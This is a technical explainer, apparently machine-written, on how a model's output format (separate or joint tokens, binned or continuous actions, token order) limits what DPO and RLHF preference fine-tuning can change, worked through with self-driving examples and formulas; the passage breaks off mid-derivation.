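# How output representation constrains what preference fine-tuning can change in a model

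## What is an output representation, and what does preference fine-tuning adjust?

An output representation, or output format, is the set of symbols or numbers that a machine-learning model can emit, the order in which it emits them, and the rule that turns them into an answer or an action. A chatbot emits pieces of text, a robot controller may emit one number per motor, and a software agent emits calls to tools. In each case another program, the decoder, reads the output and displays it or carries it out.

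Preference fine-tuning comes late in a model's training. People, or a model standing in for them, choose the better of two outputs for the same input, and training then adjusts the probability of each output so that the better kind becomes more likely. Developers commonly use it to make chatbots helpful and keep them from giving harmful answers, and autonomous driving researchers have adapted it to pairs of good and bad trajectories. By this stage, the output format is already fixed. It determines which outputs are possible and how they are divided into parts, which may limit how much of the model's behaviour the comparisons can still change.

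### One driving decision in four formats

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist. It can keep its lane or move left, and it can do either slowly or fast, which makes four possible decisions. Most people would want it to move left and pass slowly. Few would want it to keep its lane and squeeze past at speed. A model driving this car could express "move left, slowly" in any of these ways:

| Format | What the model emits | What the decoder does |
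|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | LEFT, then SLOW | Looks up a path and a target speed |
| One joint token | LEFT-SLOW | Looks up the same path and speed |
| Binned controls | Steering 5°, acceleration −1.33 m/s², then a new pair for the next instant, and so on | Sends each value to the wheel and pedals |
| Continuous trajectory | A list of positions in metres, to any number of decimals | Steers the car through the positions |

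A token is one symbol from the fixed list, called the vocabulary, that a model can output. In a language model, tokens stand for words and fragments of words, and a program called a tokenizer converts text into tokens and back. Developers can also make a token stand for a manoeuvre. In *DriveAgent-R1*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) built a driving agent on a language model that also takes images as input. The agent plans the next eight seconds as four pairs of tokens, one pair for every two seconds. One token in each pair gives the speed (accelerate, keep speed, decelerate or stop) and the other gives the path (straight, right turn or left turn).

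The joint format gives every combination of options its own token, so the vocabulary grows as the product of the number of options for each part. *Discrete-WAM* (Yao, Liu and colleagues at Xiaomi, 2026) combines a set of sideways paths with a set of speed profiles to get 400 decision tokens. Its model outputs one of these first and then fills in the detailed motion. *MotionLM* (2023), which forecasts where road users will go, uses 13 bins along each of two axes, which gives 169 motion tokens.

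Binning, which works closer to the hardware, replaces a continuous control with a short list of allowed values. The simulated cars in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) have 13 steering angles between −38 and 38 degrees and seven accelerations between −4 and 4 m/s². Robot models often use more bins. The monograph *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) lists three well-known models with 256 equal bins for each dimension of movement. Since one command covers only an instant, moving left takes many commands, and most recent robot models predict a short sequence of future commands together, called an action chunk. With H time steps and d controls, a binned chunk takes H × d tokens.

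If the decoder returns one fixed value per bin, a binned format can be no more precise than the width of a bin. For the detailed motion, Yao and colleagues use a 60-by-60 grid of accelerations as the vocabulary, but their decoder averages the grid values, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, so the result can fall between grid points. The definition of a format should therefore include the decoding rule as well as the symbols.

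In a continuous format, the last part of the network, called the action head, outputs real numbers directly, without a vocabulary. In driving, these may be positions to reach, speed and curvature over time, or raw wheel and pedal values. All three appear in the survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*. A regression head returns a single trajectory for each input. Diffusion and flow-matching heads start from random numbers and move them in small steps towards a plausible trajectory, so different random starts can produce different manoeuvres.

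Real systems mix these formats. *DriveMA* (2026) describes a model that outputs a short manoeuvre label and then a list of positions, written as ordinary text. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) learns each trajectory as 128 tokens, one for acceleration and one for curvature at each of 64 points, but uses a flow-matching head when driving.

### The model as a policy

A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, given an input. In a model that emits tokens, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

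$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If KEEP scores 2.2 and LEFT scores 0, their probabilities are 90% and 10%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. They add up to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the others.

Most such models are autoregressive, meaning that they emit tokens one at a time and condition each on those before it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of a whole output as a product:

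$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ is the input, $y$ is an output of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Suppose the car's model gives SLOW 70% and FAST 30% after KEEP, and SLOW 20% and FAST 80% after LEFT. LEFT has a probability of 0.1, so moving left slowly has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. The probability is 8% for moving left fast, 63% for staying in the lane at slow speed, and 27% for staying in the lane at fast speed.

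A joint-token model can represent the same four probabilities with one softmax over four tokens. The two models drive identically before further training, but fine-tuning on the same preference comparison may change them differently, because in the two-token model, changing the first token's probability changes the probabilities of two decisions at once.

The word "action" needs some care. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, follow the usual practice for language models and call each token an action. What matters on the road is what the car does. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, call the operation that finally takes place, together with its details, a semantic action. Several outputs can decode to the same one: a driving model that writes free text might put "move left slowly" or "slowly move left", to the same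 effect. The probability of the semantic action is the sum over all of them:

$$\Pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, d(y) = a} \pi(y \mid x)$$

In this slightly simplified form of their equation, $a$ is the semantic action and $d$ is the decoder, so the sum is over every output $y$ that the decoder maps to $a$.

### What a comparison does to the probabilities

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the older procedure for learning from preferences. Developers start from a model that has already learned from good examples, have it produce two answers to each prompt, and ask people which is better. They then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. It treats the chance that one answer beats another as a function of the gap between their scores. Finally they train the original model to earn a high score without straying too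 far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, and $\theta$ is its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of inputs, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for output $y$ on input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ and outputs sampled from the policy. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy at the start of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

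In the car example, raising LEFT from 10% to 50% without changing the choice of speed gives a divergence of 0.51. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.051, so the change improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.051. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy among outputs that the reward model can judge accurately and to stop it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

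Their own contribution, direct preference optimization or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which each output's reference probability grows or shrinks according to its reward, and they used that link to write the loss (the quantity that training makes small) in terms of the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where}\quad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

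$\mathcal{D}$ now holds triplets of an input, the preferred output $y_w$ (for "winning") and the rejected output $y_l$ (for "losing"). The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The logarithm $\Delta(y)$ measures how much more or less probable output $y$ has become since training began. The product $\beta\Delta(y)$ acts as that output's reward, so no reward model is needed.

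Suppose a person prefers LEFT, SLOW to KEEP, FAST. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. One DPO update changes the weights slightly to raise the log probability of LEFT, SLOW and lower that of KEEP, FAST. The push is stronger the more the policy's implied rewards favor the rejected decision. If several updates double the probability of the preferred decision to 4% and halve that of the rejected one to 13.5%, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. The factor that scales the push falls only from 0.50 to 0.47, so training on this pair is still far from finished.

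The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. It would have the same value if the preferred decision's probability had dropped by half and the rejected one's to an eighth. The formula doesn't include the other two decisions, "KEEP, SLOW" and "LEFT, FAST", but their probabilities generally change too, because all four must sum to one and come from the same weights.

DPO also needs a value for $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. For a token model, this is the sum of the log probabilities of the output's tokens. It is harder to compute for a flow-matching head, and the Alpamayo-R1 paper gives simpler reinforcement learning as one reason for keeping a token version of each trajectory in training.

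### Demonstrations and task rewards

Much of what researchers know about output formats comes from two other kinds of training. One is supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model an input with a good output and raises the probability of each token in that output. In robotics and driving, this is called imitation learning or behaviour cloning, and the target is a human driver's recorded actions. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need a worse output for comparison, and the model need never have produced the target. A recording of someone passing the cyclist slowly on the left will raise the probability of LEFT, SLOW even if the model would almost never have sampled it.

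Reinforcement learning on task rewards samples outputs from the model but scores them with a rule. Yang and colleagues distinguish between rewards learned from preference data and verifiable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Zheng and colleagues trained DriveAgent-R1 first on demonstrations and then on a verifiable reward, which measures how closely the planned sequence matches the recorded one and adds a term for correct formatting. They kept a KL penalty towards a reference model, so their objective resembles the one above, except that $r$ comes from a rule.

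That resemblance gives some reason to expect findings from task-reward training to hold for preference fine-tuning, at least where the method samples from the policy and penalizes divergence from the reference model. DPO on a fixed set of pairs resembles task-reward training a little less. Imitation is even less similar to preference fine-tuning, so applying its results there needs to be justified in each case.

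### Three meanings of "training cannot change this"

In the plainest sense, a format constrains a model when it has no output for a behaviour. If the car's vocabulary contains only KEEP and LEFT, no training will make it move right, because the sum that defines $\Pi(a \mid x)$ for moving right has no terms. Developers sometimes want such a limit. The simulated racing car in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) has one number for both pedals, from −1 for full brake to +1 for full throttle, so it can't press both at once. In the self-play driving team's early experiments, however, the cars struggled to stay aligned with the road because the default steering values included only sharp angles, so the team replaced some of the sharpest with gentler ones.

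Training can also fail to reach a behaviour that the format allows. In the example, LEFT, SLOW has a probability of 2%, so eight samples from that policy have about a 15% chance of including it. A method that learns only from its own samples gets no direct evidence about a decision it never samples. Developers may also narrow the search on purpose, as Yao and colleagues did when they confined their later tuning to the top-ranked of their 400 decisions. A claim that training doesn't reach a behaviour applies to a particular training run, and more samples, a smaller $\beta$ or a few demonstrations might overturn it.

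Training may also succeed in one output format without the result carrying over to another. A car that has learned to emit LEFT and then SLOW may not favour LEFT-SLOW when its developers switch to joint tokens. Mu and colleagues tested a related change on a small language model they had trained to carry out simulated web tasks. The prompt listed the available actions, each with a one-token code. When the researchers reassigned the codes without changing the correct decisions or the model's weights, its success rate fell from 85.0% to between 57.1% and 68.2%, depending on the reassignment.

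## Which behaviours can an output format express, and which does it make improbable?

An output format may have a symbol for every part of a behaviour and still rule out certain policies, because it also determines which parts the model can choose based on the others. Such limits are harder to spot than a missing symbol.

### Two heads and two safe actions

Suppose a box falls off a lorry in front of a car. The car can swerve left without braking, or it can go straight and brake. If it brakes while swerving it skids, and if it does neither it hits the box. Its network has two output heads, one for steering and one for braking. Both heads read the same internal features, but each samples its choice independently of the other. If $p$ is the probability of steering left and $q$ is the probability of braking, then

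$$P(\text{safe}) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

With both heads at 50%, each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%, so half the probability falls on unsafe ones. Adjusting only the braking head doesn't help, since the formula gives 50% for every value of $q$ as long as $p$ is 50%. Yet the car can still be perfectly safe, either by always swerving ($p=1$, $q=0$) or by always braking in its lane ($p=0$, $q=1$). It just can't swerve on some occasions and brake on others without sometimes skidding or hitting the box as well. Independence means that

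$$\pi(\text{left, brake})\,\pi(\text{straight, no brake}) = \pi(\text{left, no brake})\,\pi(\text{straight, brake})$$

so if both safe actions have some probability, both unsafe actions do too. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, illustrated the same limit with a diet of vodka and pickles 10% of the time and milk and cereal the rest. A controller that picks the drink and the food independently will sometimes serve vodka with cereal.

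Reward-based training can still succeed under this limit. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) studied a game with the same structure, in which two agents score only if they choose different actions. They proved that independent policies can learn one of the two winning combinations through reinforcement learning, and that the starting point largely determines which one. An autoregressive policy, in which the second agent's choice depends on the first's, can learn to use both. In a four-player version, where 24 of the 256 possible combinations win, the trained autoregressive policy covered all 24, while the independent policies learned only one. However, the autoregressive policies took longer to train, especially with many agents.

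Imitation is riskier. If half the recorded drivers swerved and half braked, each head fits its own data best at 50%, and the car will take an unsafe action half the time even though no driver did. *Mastering Robot Manipulation with Multimodal Prompts through Pretraining and Multi-task Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a robot arm with this fault. The arm had to put blocks back and could start with either of two. Its policy predicted each dimension of the movement independently, so it gave probability to both blocks' positions and could miss a block or put it in the wrong place. The researchers switched to predicting the dimensions one after another.

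*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If $P$ is the true distribution and $Q$ is a model that chooses each part independently, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathrm{TC}(P) + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i)$$

Here $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the distributions of part $i$ alone. The total correlation, TC, measures how strongly the parts depend on one another. Better training can shrink the sum on the right but can't change the total correlation. For drivers who either swerve or brake, each half the time, the total correlation is one bit, or 0.69 in natural logarithms, because the steering choice determines the braking choice.

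The same problem arises in diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several steps and may write several tokens in one step. *ParallelBench* (2025) gives the example of a model that, when asked to name a city, writes "New City", a blend of New York and Mexico City. According to *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), models can keep this error small only by filling in small groups of nearly independent tokens, which loses much of the speed gained by writing several at once. *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion* (2026) proposes testing for the error by counting outputs that break a rule that always holds in the data, such as the rule that brackets must match.

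Designers sometimes accept independence because a joint vocabulary grows so fast. OpenAI's Minecraft-playing agent, described in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), had 20 on/off buttons and 11 bins for each of two mouse directions, or more than 120 million combinations. The team compromised by using fewer than 9,000 joint actions, which include whether to move the mouse, and a separate head that chooses where to move it. *Imitation Learning with Concurrent Actions in 3D Games* (2018) kept all the actions independent and still did better than policies limited to one action at a time. Independence can therefore be useful, but this result doesn't show how much a joint policy would have added.

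### What the KL penalty leaves within reach

A format may allow a behaviour to which the reference model gives very little probability. How far preference fine-tuning should raise it depends on the objective from the previous section, which is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. If the policy can be any distribution at all, the best one for a given input is

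$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

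The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence from $\pi^*$ is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this solution.

If one behaviour earns $g$ more reward than everything else, the optimum multiplies its odds by $e^{g/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference probability of one in a million, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000 but raises the probability to only about 2%. A gap of 2 raises it to 99.8%. Even odds require a gap of $\beta \ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, about 13.8$\beta$, or 1.38 here. The decision to pass the cyclist slowly on the left, which started at 2%, reaches even odds with a gap of only 3.9$\beta$.

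If an output has zero probability, preference fine-tuning cannot make it more likely, however high its reward. A softmax over finite scores never gives exactly zero, so a zero probability must have another cause, such as a symbol missing from the vocabulary or a decoder that blocks certain tokens.

Training may also fall well short of $\pi^*$. If a method trains only on the model's own samples, a one-in-a-million behaviour has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples. Lowering $\beta$ raises the behaviour's probability under $\pi^*$ but doesn't make it more likely to appear in the first batch of samples. DPO can train on the behaviour directly if someone supplies a preference pair that contains it.

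The formula also shows when independent heads limit preference fine-tuning. Suppose both of the car's heads start at 50%, and safe actions get a reward of 1 and unsafe ones 0. With $\beta$ at 1, the ideal policy is safe 73% of the time and uses both safe actions equally. Independent heads can't express that mixture, and their best setting is to stay at 50%, because for any $\beta$ of 0.5 or more, moving towards either safe action increases the divergence penalty by more than it increases the reward. With a weaker penalty, $\beta$ at 0.1, the best setting commits almost entirely to one safe action and is safe more than 99.9% of the time, so the format prevents very little of the possible improvement.

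### When several outputs mean the same action

Since a semantic action's probability is the sum over all the outputs that decode to it, the chain rule for KL divergence splits the penalty in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,\Pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \sum_a \Pi(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

Here $\Pi(a)$ is that sum for action $a$, and $\pi(\cdot \mid a)$ describes how the policy divides it among the different outputs, such as two wordings of the same manoeuvre. The first term is the cost of changing what the model does, and the sum is the cost of changing how it words it. If the reward depends only on the action, changing the wording costs something and earns nothing, so the best policy leaves the wording alone. The optimum then has the same form as before, but over actions:

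$$\Pi^*(a) \propto \Pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose 1,000 outputs decode to the same action and each has a probability of one in a million. The action's total probability is then 0.1%, and a reward gap of 1 with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to about 96%, compared with 2% for an action that has only one such output. The total probability also determines how often the action appears in samples. But if only one of the 1,000 outputs is rewarded, most of this advantage disappears. Moving all of the action's probability to that output adds $\ln 1000$, or 6.9, to the divergence.

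A similar sum appears when a model chooses one token at a time. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show that the ideal probability of each token depends on the rewards of its possible continuations, weighted by their probability under the reference model. In the cyclist example, let LEFT, SLOW have a reward of 1 and every other decision 0, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The token LEFT then has a value of 0.84 under the ideal policy, rather than 1, because the reference model follows it with SLOW only 20% of the time. The policy's target therefore combines the reward with the reference model's probabilities, and Shi and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to learn than the reward alone.

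### The softmax bottleneck

The softmax in a large language model can't output every possible set of probabilities, although we have assumed so far that it can. The last internal layer may produce a vector of a few thousand numbers, while the vocabulary often has many tens of thousands of tokens. The output layer stores a vector of weights for each token and computes the token's score as the dot product of the two vectors. If the internal vector has $D$ numbers, a table of scores with one row per context has a rank of at most $D$, so every row is a combination of at most $D$ basic patterns. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that if the true log probabilities have a rank above $D+1$, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however good the rest of the network is.

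In the most extreme case, the internal vector is a single number $h$. If LEFT, KEEP and RIGHT have weights of −1, 0 and 1, their scores are $-h$, 0 and $h$, so KEEP never scores higher than both other tokens, and its probability never exceeds one third. Two numbers are enough to solve this problem, because the tokens' weight vectors can then lie at different points on a circle. An internal vector that points towards one of them gives that token the highest score, and a longer vector brings that token's probability closer to 1. Godey and Artzi (2026) proved in *Lost in Backpropagation* that with two or more dimensions a model can give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

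A trained model's weights might not be arranged so conveniently, but the evidence is reassuring. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) reports that tokens that can never rank first are possible but rare. Basri and Jacobs (2026) showed in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random output layer can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens.

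A model still can't produce certain mixtures of tokens. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives the example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose weight vectors tend to form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram is exact, the probabilities of "king" and "woman" multiply to the same number as those of "queen" and "man", so a model can't divide its probability between "king" and "woman" without giving some to the other two. The same equation applies to the steering and braking heads, and joint tokens could also be constrained by it if their weight vectors formed a parallelogram. But a driving vocabulary of a few hundred tokens is usually smaller than the width of the internal layer. In that case, the rank sets no limit, and training can move the vectors out of the parallelogram.

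Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck harms learning more than expression. Each training step computes a gradient, which specifies how the score of every token in the vocabulary should change. The gradient has to pass back through the output layer to reach the rest of the network, and that layer lets through only as many dimensions as the internal vector has. In five families of language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, the gradient lost 95–99% of its size at this layer.

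To test whether the output layer's rank matters, researchers trained eight models of about two billion parameters with the same internal layers, but limited that rank to values from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss about 16 times faster. The researchers also invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Their network could in principle express this language with any vocabulary size, but as they increased the vocabulary towards 131,072 symbols, training eventually failed at every learning rate they tried.

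The 95–99% figure probably overstates how much useful information is lost. In Llama 3.1 70B, the push towards the correct token kept its direction, and the largest parts of the gradient still resembled the original. These experiments concern pretraining, in which a model learns language from scratch. Gradients from DPO and reinforcement learning pass through the same layer, so they should shrink in a similar way, but fine-tuning may be harmed much less because it starts from a model whose likely tokens are already sensible. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a second route for both predictions and gradients to ease both problems.

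### Preference tuning when the ideal policy is out of reach

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ may lie outside the policy class, the set of policies a network can represent with some choice of weights. This can happen when the network has independent heads, or when it is small or partly frozen. DPO's derivation assumes that $\pi^*$ lies inside the class. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), instead searches the class for the policy that does best on its reward model.

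DPO and reinforcement learning can give quite different results with the steering and braking heads. Suppose people compare every pair of the four actions equally often. They prefer not braking when the car swerves and braking when it goes straight, so these comparisons push the braking head equally in opposite directions. The pushes on the steering head also cancel, so DPO leaves both heads at 50% for any $\beta$. With an accurate reward model and $\beta$ at 0.1, reinforcement learning can improve on this once chance variation tips the heads towards one of the safe actions.

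Shi and colleagues worked out the general pattern, assuming unlimited comparisons, perfect optimization, and human choices that follow the same logistic function of the reward gap that DPO uses. They measured success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express $\pi^*$? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach $\pi^*$ |
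| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches $\pi^*$; RLHF may do worse |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either may win |

The proof for the second row uses three actions, two equally good and one bad. The policy's features place the bad action exactly halfway between the good ones, so making one good action more likely than the bad one makes the other good action less likely than the bad one. The comparisons cancel, and DPO leaves all three actions equally likely. RLHF can nearly eliminate the bad action by putting almost all the probability on one of the good ones. Online DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons on fresh samples from the policy, doesn't always close the gap with RLHF either.

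Shi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they left the whole policy trainable but froze most of the reward model, online DPO did better. Both results match the theory. The experiment restricted which weights could be trained and did not vary the output format, so applying the results to output formats is an inference.

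Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) found in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can make a policy worse. DPO picks the policy whose implied rewards best fit the comparisons. If no policy fits them all, the result depends on which pairs people compared most often. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, perfect optimization and a $\beta$ large enough to keep the policy near the reference model.

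Their example has three equally likely answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, which sets their scores to $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0, so raising A's score always lowers B's. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises A because people prefer it to C. With $\beta$ at 10, the probability of the best answer, B, falls from 33.3% to about 30.1%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. If most comparisons are between A and B, DPO raises B, and the average reward rises. RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise the average reward in both cases.

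To fix this, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each answer in the training data an extra adjustable number. These numbers can absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express, so that it no longer distorts the policy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general set of compared answers and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The original model scored 25.4%, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on comparisons from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The improvement fits their theory but doesn't prove that a limited policy class held DPO back, since the extra numbers might also help in other ways.

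### Which limits matter for large models?

Large text models mostly avoid the two-heads problem because they write one token at a time. As Fu and colleagues point out, a policy that conditions each choice on the earlier ones can represent any joint distribution. This holds only if each choice is unrestricted. The softmax bottleneck does restrict it, but seems to leave enough freedom among the likely tokens. The strict limits that remain for these models are mostly missing symbols and blocked tokens. Independence between outputs is a more serious concern for robot policies with separate heads and for diffusion language models that write many tokens per step.

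Low reference probability affects every format. It is probably the most common obstacle in large text models, because a model may be able to write almost anything and still almost never write the answer people want.

It is less clear how much DPO's trouble with limited policy classes matters at scale. The proofs rely on policies with very few parameters, whereas a large network has billions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum when the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, provided that DPO's ideal solution lies within the policy class. The researchers then tested 1.4-billion-parameter models on summarization, training the reward model and the policy from the same starting model on the same comparisons. GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% for online DPO, in which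 the reward model ranked fresh samples. Their preferred explanation is that judging summaries is easier to learn than writing them, so the reward model makes better use of the same data. When reinforcement learning beats DPO on a large model, the policy class may therefore explain little of the difference.

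## How does the order of outputs decide what a comparison changes?

By the chain rule of probability, a model can emit the parts of an answer in any order and still represent every joint distribution over them. A driving policy that emits a manoeuvre $m$ and a speed $s$ can use either of these:

$$\pi(m, s) = \pi(m)\,\pi(s \mid m) = \pi(s)\,\pi(m \mid s)$$

The policy in the cyclist example chose the manoeuvre first. A policy that chooses the speed first gives the four decisions the same probabilities if it chooses SLOW 65% of the time, then LEFT 3% of the time after SLOW and 23% of the time after FAST. For an answer with $K$ parts, *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) gives the number of possible orders as $K!$. The ideal policy $\pi^*$ is the same for every order, because its formula contains only the probabilities and rewards of whole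 outputs.

The objection is right about what a flexible enough policy can express, but training adjusts the probability of each part given the earlier parts, and these conditional probabilities differ from one order to another. Many different policies also fit a single preference pair equally well, and the order helps determine which of them training reaches.

### Some orders are easier to learn

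In *OrderGPT*, Yang, Lyu and Hu (2026) studied sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Predicting such a sequence in order is easy because the previous symbol is always available. A model that predicts the third symbol straight after the first has to average over every possible second symbol. They constructed sequences for which the natural order needs only two numbers in the network's last internal vector, while an order that skips the second symbol needs at least $V-1$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. If the vector is too narrow, a model trained on random orders does worse than one trained on the natural order, even with unlimited data. This is the softmax bottleneck again, so order can sometimes also limit what a model can express, at least when the vocabulary is large.

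They also trained language models of about 125 million parameters. One model learned its own order, which ended up almost exactly left to right, and reached a perplexity of 39.2 on WikiText-103. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) A model with the same training schedule but an arbitrary final order reached 51.8. But on a table of US census records, an arbitrary fixed order of columns was nearly as good as the learned one, with an average loss per column of 0.3260 against 0.3255. How much the order matters evidently depends on the data. None of these models learned from preferences, so the results show that order affects learning in general, but they don't show whether it affects what a comparison changes.

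### Shared beginnings cancel

For DPO, part of the answer is exact. Let $\delta_t(y)$ be the change in the log probability of token $t$ since the start of training:

$$\delta_t(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The whole output's $\Delta(y)$ is the sum of these terms. Suppose the preferred and rejected outputs first differ at position $k$. Before $k$, both have the same tokens after the same earlier tokens, so their terms are equal and the subtraction removes them:

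$$\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) = \sum_{t \ge k} \delta_t(y_w) - \sum_{t \ge k} \delta_t(y_l)$$

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derived this cancellation in *TAB-PO* for models that extract structured records from text. It holds for any network weights, so the gradients of the shared terms cancel too. DPO therefore treats a shared beginning as if it were part of the input.

DPO therefore gives no direct help with a token that both outputs share at the start. If the car rarely moves left, comparing "left, slow" with "left, fast" won't directly teach it to move left more often, whereas a demonstration of "left, slow" would. Some reinforcement learning methods deliberately exclude the shared part. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), several answers continue from the same beginning, and their loss skips the shared tokens.

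Identical tokens after position $k$ generally don't cancel. The model computes the probability of LEFT in a different context after SLOW than after FAST, and training can change one probability without changing the other. When two structured records are compared, the punctuation and field names after the first difference therefore stay in the loss, even though both records contain them. Fodeh and colleagues found that the tokens that decide whether a record is correct made up only about 20% of the output in one of their datasets and 13% in the other.

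### One comparison in two orders

The simplest policy is a table with one adjustable number for each two-way choice. The number is the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two options' probabilities, so zero means each option has a 50% chance. A manoeuvre-first policy has three numbers: one for LEFT against KEEP, one for SLOW against FAST after LEFT, and one for SLOW against FAST after KEEP. A speed-first policy also has three. All six start at zero, so both policies drive the same way at first.

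A person now prefers "left, slow" to "left, fast". DPO's update points along the gradient of the margin, which is the log probability of the preferred output minus that of the rejected one. A unit step adds to each number the derivative of the margin with respect to that number.

When the manoeuvre comes first, the probability of LEFT cancels and the margin is the log odds of SLOW after LEFT. That number rises from 0 to 1, which gives SLOW a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, after LEFT. The other two numbers stay at zero.

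With the speed first, the outputs differ from the first token. Let $a$ be the log odds of SLOW, $b$ those of LEFT after SLOW, and $c$ those of LEFT after FAST. The margin is

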